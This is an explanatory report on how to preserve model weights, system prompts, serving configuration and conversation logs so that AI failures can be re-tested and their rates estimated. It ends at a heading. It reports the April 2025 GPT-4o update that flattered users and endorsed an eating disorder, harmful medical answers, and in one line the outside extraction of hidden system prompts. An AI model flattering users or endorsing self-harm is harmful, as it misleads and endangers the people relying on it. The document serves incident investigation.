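# Preserving deployed AI models, system prompts and conversation logs for re-testing failures

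## Why re-testing needs the original system

Re-testing an AI system means running it many times on the input that led to a failure, to estimate how often that failure happens. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, so a single bad answer doesn't show whether the failure is common or rare. Re-testing requires the system that failed and the input it received, but the company may have changed or deleted both by the time anyone asks for them.

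The version of ChatGPT that failed in April 2025 was gone within days. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. One user, feigning an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites this exchange from Bloomberg's reporting. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company revised the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

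An investigator with a copy of that exchange might want to know, in September, how often such users would have got a similar reply. Typing the message into ChatGPT then would test a different system. In the last week of April alone, the name GPT-4o covered at least three systems: the earlier model, the updated model with its launch instructions, and the updated model with the revised ones.

### The parts of a deployed system

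A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A *snapshot* is a stored copy of the weights from a given date. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company running the model places before the user's messages, usually hidden from the user. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the GPT-4o instructions from before and after the Sunday fix. The launch version contained a line about adapting to the user over the course of the conversation. Willison could compare the two only because an outsider skilled at extracting hidden prompts happened to have captured both.

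*Configuration* covers everything besides the weights that shapes output: the system prompt, sampling settings, filters, tools, and serving software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that even the number of graphics chips used to run a model can change its responses. The *context* is all the text and data the model received before producing a given output, including earlier messages and any documents or search results. The system prompt is part of both the configuration and the context, since the model receives it as text. A *conversation log* is the company's record of inputs and outputs, with details such as the time and the model version. The log is often the only place to find the context, but the company may have deleted it.

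### Why one output settles little

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

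Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine, and the first word of the reply can only be "No", "Perhaps" or "Yes", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The chosen word becomes part of the text that the model continues, so if "Yes" is drawn, the model tends to go on to justify it.

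Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. Load changes how many requests the server processes together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, all matching for the first 102 tokens. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models run repeatedly on fixed prompts at temperature 0 still failed about 5.5% of the time on average, and more often at higher temperatures.

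How much a model's response varies between samples depends on the prompt. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt in its test sets. On some prompts, the model's course of action was effectively settled before it began to reason, but on others it varied from run to run, and individual sentences in the written reasoning shifted it. Because of this variation, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call a single sample inadequate for working out what caused a model's decision.

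*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest demonstration. It tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, sampling one answer per request at temperature 0 and then 10,000 per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in the second. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% in the first test but reached 63.9% in the second, a difference between the models that the single answers did not show. The second set of figures needs some care because another model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, its errors alone would make about 63% of requests appear to have at least one harmful answer. Still, a single harmless answer is weak evidence that a request won't produce a harmful one.

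A single bad answer is also weak evidence that a system fails often. The hunger exchange is weaker still, since it reached the press because it was alarming, not because it was picked at random. Angell and colleagues point out that if a system gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average. The transcript of that output would look just like the transcript of a failure that happens half the time.

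### Estimating the failure rate

The quantity to estimate is the *failure rate*:

$$p = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{weights, configuration, context})$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a given system produces the failure in a given context. Changing either the system or the context defines a different $p$. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A prompt that the user reconstructs from memory may therefore have a quite different failure rate from the one the user typed.

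A medical case shows what a re-test can establish when all three conditions are missing. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors had no conversation log, and the dates only allowed them to narrow the model to ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account more believable, but it is one run of what may be the wrong model, on a question he may not have asked. The doctors wrote that nobody will ever know with certainty what he read.

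With the original system and context in hand, estimation is simple. The investigator fixes a rule for what counts as a failure, runs the system $n$ times, starting each time from the same context with nothing carried over from the previous run, and counts the failures, $k$. The estimate is $\hat p = k/n$. Take an invented case in which a preserved system gives the dangerous advice in 12 of 400 runs, a rate of 3%. Chance alone would move that figure if someone repeated the whole exercise, so the investigator should report a range as well. The Wilson interval, a standard method for yes/no outcomes, gives one:

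$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval ($z = 1.96$) runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

The more familiar textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when failures are rare or runs are few. With zero failures, its width is zero, which would imply certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. In tests reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95% Wilson intervals on 15 yes/no results contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data.

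Re-testing one conversation may take a few hundred runs, because a handful can easily mislead. If the system fails in 3% of runs, a single re-run shows no failure 97% of the time, and twenty re-runs all show no failure more than half the time.

Having the weights also helps investigators measure much rarer failures, which takes many samples by plain repetition. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that harmful outputs become common, sample from the altered model, and then multiply each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repetition, and it could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so an investigator with only a chat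 window cannot use it.

### Testing the patched system instead

Now suppose the company kept no copy, and the investigator runs the invented example on the patched system that replaced it. In 400 runs it never gives the dangerous advice. That doesn't show a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the upper limit by setting that chance equal to 5%:

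$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is the *rule of three*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety investigators use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. For 400 runs without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 3/400, so the patched system's failure rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

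All of that concerns the patched system. The old system's failure rate could have been 3%, 30% or one in a million, and the 400 clean runs would look the same. More runs would not help. With 40,000 clean runs, the bound would tighten to 0.0075%, but it would still be a bound on the new system's rate. Repetition reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from testing a different system from the one that failed. If anything, the larger test is more likely to mislead someone careless, because a very precise figure is easy to mistake for an answer to the original question.

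*Diviner* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to diagnose faults in large computing infrastructure. A valid replay must use the original alert, the saved responses of every tool, and the model and configuration versions of the time. Even so, according to the paper, replay cannot recover evidence that nobody saved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and deployers should retain for investigators. Investigators may still lack some of the context, because companies deploying a model may be unable to adequately monitor what users put into it (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

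### What the estimate is for

One use of the original system is to find the cause of a failure. OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o episode to changes in training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, had earlier written of a system message with "unintended behavior effects". Both explanations may be right. Someone with the old and new weights and the old and new system prompts could run the hunger message on all four combinations and measure how much each change affected the failure rate. Outsiders can't run this test because they have only the prompts.

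Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, apply the same logic to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. They restore a simulated office to its exact state before a chosen step, substitute one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They measure the effect as the success rate of these runs minus that of five runs that keep the agent's original action. They began with 78 failures, all on tasks where the agent had failed at least two of three attempts, and discarded 16 because the agent succeeded in at least two of five tries when restarted with its original action. Without that comparison, they would have credited a proposed fix with successes that were due to luck.

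Checking whether a fix worked also requires comparing two failure rates. In the invented example, the interval for the old system's rate starts at 1.7% and the upper bound for the new system's rate is 0.75%, so the patch very probably reduced the failure rate in that context. If investigators had only the patched system, 400 clean runs would not show that the patch worked, because they would expect the same result from a useless patch to a system that had failed once in 100,000 runs.

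The estimate also bears on foreseeability, that is, whether the developer could reasonably have found the problem before release. At a rate of 3%, a hundred trial runs of that context would have exposed the failure with a probability of about 95%. At one in 100,000, the same odds would have taken some 300,000 runs. (Whether anyone should have thought to test that context is a separate matter.)

A failure rate alone cannot show that the failure caused the harm. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Re-tests of the original system could estimate how often it gave such advice in his context, but determining whether he would otherwise have gone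 to a doctor in time requires evidence about him and his illness.

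## What counts as the same system

The formula for the failure rate holds the weights, the configuration and the context fixed. In a commercial service, those three terms cover about a dozen separate things, which may be spread across more than one company.

| Component | Who usually holds it | How it can change an output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the model is open | They determine the score of every possible next token |
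| Numerical precision | Whoever runs the servers | Coarser rounding shifts the scores and can swap the top two tokens |
| Serving software and hardware | Whoever runs the servers, often a cloud company | Different chips and routines add numbers in different orders, and bugs can corrupt the scores |
| Sampling settings | The company whose product calls the model | Temperature and cut-offs determine which tokens the draw can pick, and how often |
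| Reasoning effort | The product company sets a default, which users can sometimes change | A model that reasons for less time may reach a different answer |
| System prompt | The product company | One added line can alter length, tone or quality |
| Routing | Whoever runs the servers | A request may reach a server with different settings, or a different model |
| Filters | The developer, the product company or both | They can block a reply, replace it or trigger another attempt |
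| User memory | The product company, in the user's account | It adds details from past conversations to the context |
| Retrieved documents | The owner of the website or database | They supply facts, and errors, that the model repeats |
| Tool state | An outside service, or the user's own computer | The same action can return a different result |
| Date | The log, if it has timestamps | It may appear in the context, and it affects what a search returns |

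Weights stay fixed between releases, but the route and the retrieved documents can differ between two requests sent a second apart. Re-testing the model without the live service's filters also counts as failures any dangerous replies that the service would have blocked before the user saw them.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the randomness of token sampling from variation that enters elsewhere. A program can repeat its random draws by reusing the *seed*, the number that starts its random-number generator, but this doesn't stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out. In the paper's running example, a customer-support agent handles a refund dispute, and its behaviour depends on the conversation, the refund policy it has retrieved, its available tools, the order database and the clock.

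### Three standards of sameness

A restored system can match the original more or less closely. *Exact replay* means the restored system produces the original reply again, token for token. *The same distribution* means it gives every possible reply the same probability as the original did, though any single reply may differ. A *stand-in* is a later or similar system that investigators test because they can't get the original.

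*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the conditions for exact replay. The definition holds fixed the weights, the number formats and every hardware and software feature that affects the computed values. A system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator get bit-identical scores and identical tokens at every position that both outputs reach. This must be true regardless of how the server groups and schedules the requests.

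A little notation shows which standard a failure rate needs. Write the reply as

$$Y = f(W, c, r, b)$$

where $W$ is the weights and configuration, $c$ is the context, $r$ is the random draws, and $b$ is whatever else the server was processing at the time. In a deterministic system, $b$ makes no difference. If $F$ is the set of replies that count as failures, the failure rate is

$$p = P_{r,b}\big(f(W,c,r,b)\in F\big)$$

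The probability is over $r$ and $b$, so a re-test has to let them vary with the same distribution as in live service. Exact replay fixes both, so 400 exact replays of a failure would yield 400 failures whether the true rate was 50% or one in a million. Exact replay can help show that a system produced a disputed transcript, but it can't measure how often the system fails. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly that models shouldn't be forced into a single deterministic output, because the variation is itself worth measuring.

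The match need not be perfect. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of replies. The failures are one such set, so

$$|p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{original}}| \le \delta$$

How small $\delta$ must be depends on the failure rate being measured. A gap of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when the rate is 3%. But if the restored system fails once in 10,000 runs, the same gap means the original's rate could be anywhere from zero to 11 in 10,000. Bounding $\delta$ requires statistical tests on samples from both systems, so nobody can bound it for a stand-in without samples from the original.

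### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, and the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store a model's scores as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

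Server load affects the order of addition because the routines that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together. Another common explanation was that graphics chips (GPUs) run many operations at once, so a sum might depend on which one finished first. However, Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

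Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. The replies first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common full reply appeared only 78 times. Thinking Machines then switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

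Chips and number formats also matter. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in live services, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question maths test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, or fewer than three questions. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. On a set of 500 problems, rounding in BF16 made more than 90% of the same model's answers diverge somewhere between setups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point.

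These changes happen when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how narrow the gap has to be for one small model. They compared 32,640 token choices the model made when processing each text alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. In a 16-bit format, 62 choices changed, and in all 62 the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Running each text alone a second time changed none.

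They also found that batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the choices, while a batch of 32 changed it in none. An investigator who tested a server only at 512 tokens would find perfect repeatability and wrongly expect it at every length and batch size.

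Most chatbots run above temperature 0, where rounding errors slightly change the probabilities from which each token is sampled. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times per setting alongside varying sets of other questions, and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position. The probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs for about 90% of these tokens, and by as much as 5% for roughly 1%. Tokens with intermediate probabilities varied most, because a small change in score has little effect on a probability already close to 0 or 1.

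That noise probably doesn't change a failure rate by much. Yuan and colleagues ran their least stable model on the 30 questions in six setups, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Its mean accuracy had a standard deviation across the setups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per question and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute the spread largely to limited precision. But random sampling alone could produce a spread of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 points with 64, so these figures don't show that any setup made the model more or less accurate.

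### Exact replay and its price

Engineers can now replay a model's outputs exactly, and the slowdown this causes is shrinking. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels took 42 seconds to run a job of 1,000 requests that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so it can repeat a reply sampled at any temperature. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds between 4% and 17% to the time per token on two large models. In the same tests, the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took from 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal serving. At least one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has built batch-invariant kernels into its training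 and serving software from the start, with minimal loss of speed according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

A mode labeled "deterministic" needs checking on the hardware and model in use. vLLM supports its batch-invariant mode only on listed hardware, and Qin and colleagues found that whether such modes work also depends on the model. They varied the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt, whether it computed a passage all at once or token by token, and whether it reused earlier computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched to the last bit in every comparison. On Gemma-3-4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in all four kinds of test. Qin and colleagues' own system, which comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

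To exactly replay a failure that happened on an ordinary server, an investigator would need to know how the server had grouped the request with others at each step. Switching on a deterministic mode afterwards does not help, because it makes new runs repeatable by running the old weights on different kernels.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

Ordinary rounding has a mild effect, but faults in serving can be much worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that degraded the replies of its Claude models in August and September 2025, and attributes the degradation to infrastructure alone.

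A routing error had the widest reach. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the episode had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much lower on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

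A second fault began on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions. Anthropic says the fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

The remaining bug was in the step that picks out the most likely tokens. Claude computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code into chip instructions, converted some operations to 32 bits. The two sets of operations could rank different tokens highest, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token as a result. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding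 a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were running.

Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and found user complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, but rolled back the change as a precaution. (Privacy controls on staff access to conversations had slowed the debugging in general.) Sonnet 4 may never have had the bug, or it may have failed only under some combination of batch size and neighbouring operations that the engineers didn't recreate. Running the Sonnet 4 weights on the repaired software could not show which explanation is right. The possible dependence on batch size is also a reason to match the live service's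 batch sizes in a re-test, even though ordinary rounding barely affects a failure rate.

### One model name, several failure rates

The routing error raises the question of whose failure rate a re-test should estimate. If a share $m$ of requests goes to the wrong servers, the rate across all traffic is a weighted average:

$$p = (1-m)\,p_{\text{right}} + m\,p_{\text{wrong}}$$

Anthropic did not publish failure rates for the two groups of servers, so this example uses invented ones. Some failure occurs in 10% of misrouted requests and 1% of the others. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 10%, or 1.07%. If 16% are misrouted, it is 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 10%, or 2.44%. In both cases, a user stuck on the wrong server has a failure rate of 10%. A regulator asking how much harm the service did would want the overall rates, but someone investigating what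 happened to that user would badly underestimate the user's failure rate by relying on them.

If nobody recorded the route, an investigator can only estimate the chance that a failure came from the wrong server. In the worst hour, misrouted requests would account for 1.6 percentage points of the 2.44% failure rate, so the chance for a randomly chosen failure is about 66%. In early August it is only about 7%. If the same user's next message also failed, the early August figure would rise to about 45%, assuming both messages went to the same server and the failures were otherwise independent.

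Sticky routing can also ruin a re-test that goes through the public service. Four hundred runs from one account might all land on the same server and give a failure rate near 1% or near 10%, and the tester would have no way to tell which server it was. The Wilson interval around that result would be misleadingly narrow, because the formula treats the runs as independent draws from the overall traffic.

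### Claude Code in spring 2026

In the next case, the servers worked properly but the product around the model changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes. None of them affected the API, which software developers use to send requests directly to Anthropic's models.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the program explained this, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

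Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new turn. To make resuming a session cheaper after more than an hour idle, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. The model continued to edit files and call tools with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

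On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

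For someone using Opus 4.6 on default settings, the dates work out as follows.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Caching bug | Brevity line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

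That makes five configurations of one model in under seven weeks, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which one a user had. Users could set the effort themselves, and the caching bug affected only sessions that they left idle and then resumed. The fix came in a numbered release, so the configuration also depended on which version was on the user's computer.

Anthropic's staff had the weights, the source code and the user reports, but at first they couldn't reproduce the caching bug. An internal experiment with message queuing interfered, as did an unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. In effect, the staff had unknowingly been testing a different system from the one that had failed for users.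 An outsider who sent the same tasks to Opus 4.6 through the API would also have been testing a different system, with the right weights but none of the three changes.

A complete transcript would not have solved the problem either, because the program was stripping the earlier reasoning from the conversation before the model received it. An investigator who fed the full conversation back in would have restored that reasoning and probably found nothing wrong. To reproduce this failure, the log has to contain the request as the model received it.

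### What a weights-only archive misses

In both Anthropic cases, a perfect snapshot of the weights would not have reproduced the failure. Such a snapshot leaves out the system prompts, filter rules, sampling code and serving software, which engineers could restore for a given day from dated copies. But the route, the effort level, the contents of the user's memory, the retrieved documents and the tool results are specific to each request. If the service doesn't record them at the time, engineers probably can't reconstruct them all later.

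Recording the hardware and software that produced a reply is at least partly practical. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), an improved feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They also compared the raw tokens that successive versions of the software had sent to the model over several months, and found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools, which they judged harmless. However, a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made some replies switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

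Hardware is harder to keep than files. OpenAI ran its tests on each type of chip in use, found that some of the older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them from service. Anyone who re-tests a Codex failure from before the removal on the remaining machines may be testing a slightly better system than the one that failed, even with the right weights, software and context.

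## Updates made without notice

Companies often change their live AI systems, and they may tell users beforehand, afterwards or never. A *silent update* is a change they never tell users about. Even when a company announces every change, users may not know which system replied to them, because one name can refer to several systems.

### How one name comes to cover several systems

The less detail an update announcement gives, the less it helps an investigator. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4o but wrote that it was still working out how to describe such changes in detail.

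A *moving name* always leads to the newest model. Developers who send requests to chat-latest get a model currently running in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records four replacements of that model between June and November 2026. The name's definition also changed, from ChatGPT's newest "Instant" model in June to the newest model for paying users by October. ChatGPT's menu has a "Latest" option, which moves users to new releases automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Users who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it.

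In a *staged rollout*, an update reaches users gradually, so the old and new versions run side by side and the date of a conversation isn't enough to tell which one replied. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026, the company began giving GPT-6 to paying users that day and planned to start on the free and cheapest plans the next day. The name GPT-6 also covered different models depending on the user's plan and settings. Most paying users were to get GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna, while the "Pro" setting used GPT-6 Astra.

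In a *per-request switch*, the service sends one message to a different model from the one the user chose, without any update. It may do this because the topic is sensitive or the user has run out of an allowance. For example, ChatGPT automatically moves users on its $200 plan to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking when they use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro.

### What developers promise about versions

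A *pinned version* is a model name or address that is meant to keep serving the same model. OpenAI calls its pinned versions snapshots and says they "lock in a specific version of the model". OpenAI's *chat-latest* includes that wording, but the only snapshot it lists is chat-latest itself. A developer who finds a failure in chat-latest therefore cannot pin the version that produced it.

A model's name can also stay the same when the software around its weights changes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised developers to rerun their evaluations if they used images. OpenAI announced this change, but the changelog lists no identifier for the faulty version. OpenAI would have to restore the bug to re-test a failure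 from those three days, such as a misread X-ray.

Google sorts its model names into four types. "Stable" models "usually don't change". Google gives at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing "preview" models, while "experimental" models may change or disappear. "Latest" names switch to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. For example, gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day that model became generally available, according to a Google changelog reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google Cloud says that a request to a retired model on its platform typically returns an error, so the developer at least learns that the model is gone.

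Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, made a firmer promise in their 2025 developer documentation that the model behind a name containing a date would not change. Both companies also offered undated names that they switched to newer versions.

All these promises concern developer interfaces. In ChatGPT, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, keeping the name each time. OpenAI also moves old conversations to new models. When it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, chats that had used GPT-5.1 Instant continued on GPT-5.3 Instant. A user who reopens such a chat and asks the question again is testing a different model from the one that first answered it.

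### An early dispute about GPT-4

Dated versions let outsiders check the first well-known claim that a model had got worse without notice. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its first edition reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of programs it wrote that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

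Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that these tests partly measured something other than ability. Every number in the first test was prime. After trying composite numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". The programs often failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test tried to run them too.

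Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test and found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of primes and composites. The June version did no better than that, but the March version did, so some of the decline was probably real. The formatting change also mattered to anyone whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the rule the tester set in advance.

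### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release note of 25 April 2025 mentioned the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but not in a way that would have alerted anyone. The note described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive. A week later, OpenAI said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and admitted that the note had contained too little information.

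The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, however, and released the model because of the positive results.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, so for part of two days different users had different models, and this happened again during the rollback. After the rollback, only OpenAI could re-test the withdrawn version, and only if it had kept a copy.

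Restoring that one model might not be enough. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. A re-test from a new account could therefore underestimate the failure rate for a long-standing user. OpenAI also suspected that the changes had caused the sycophancy in combination. To confirm that, its engineers would need versions of the model trained with only some of the changes.

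OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes, but its record since then is mixed. On 6 June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. That version had been live for less than a week, and the release notes have no entry for its deployment.

A second case began on 10 January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings. By mistake, it also shortened the Extended setting, which users choose for harder questions. It shortened Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. The notes cover these changes in one entry dated 4 February, 25 days after the first. The entry doesn't give the thinking times, so an outsider with access to GPT-5.2 still couldn't recreate the January settings.

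### Grok and the publication of system prompts

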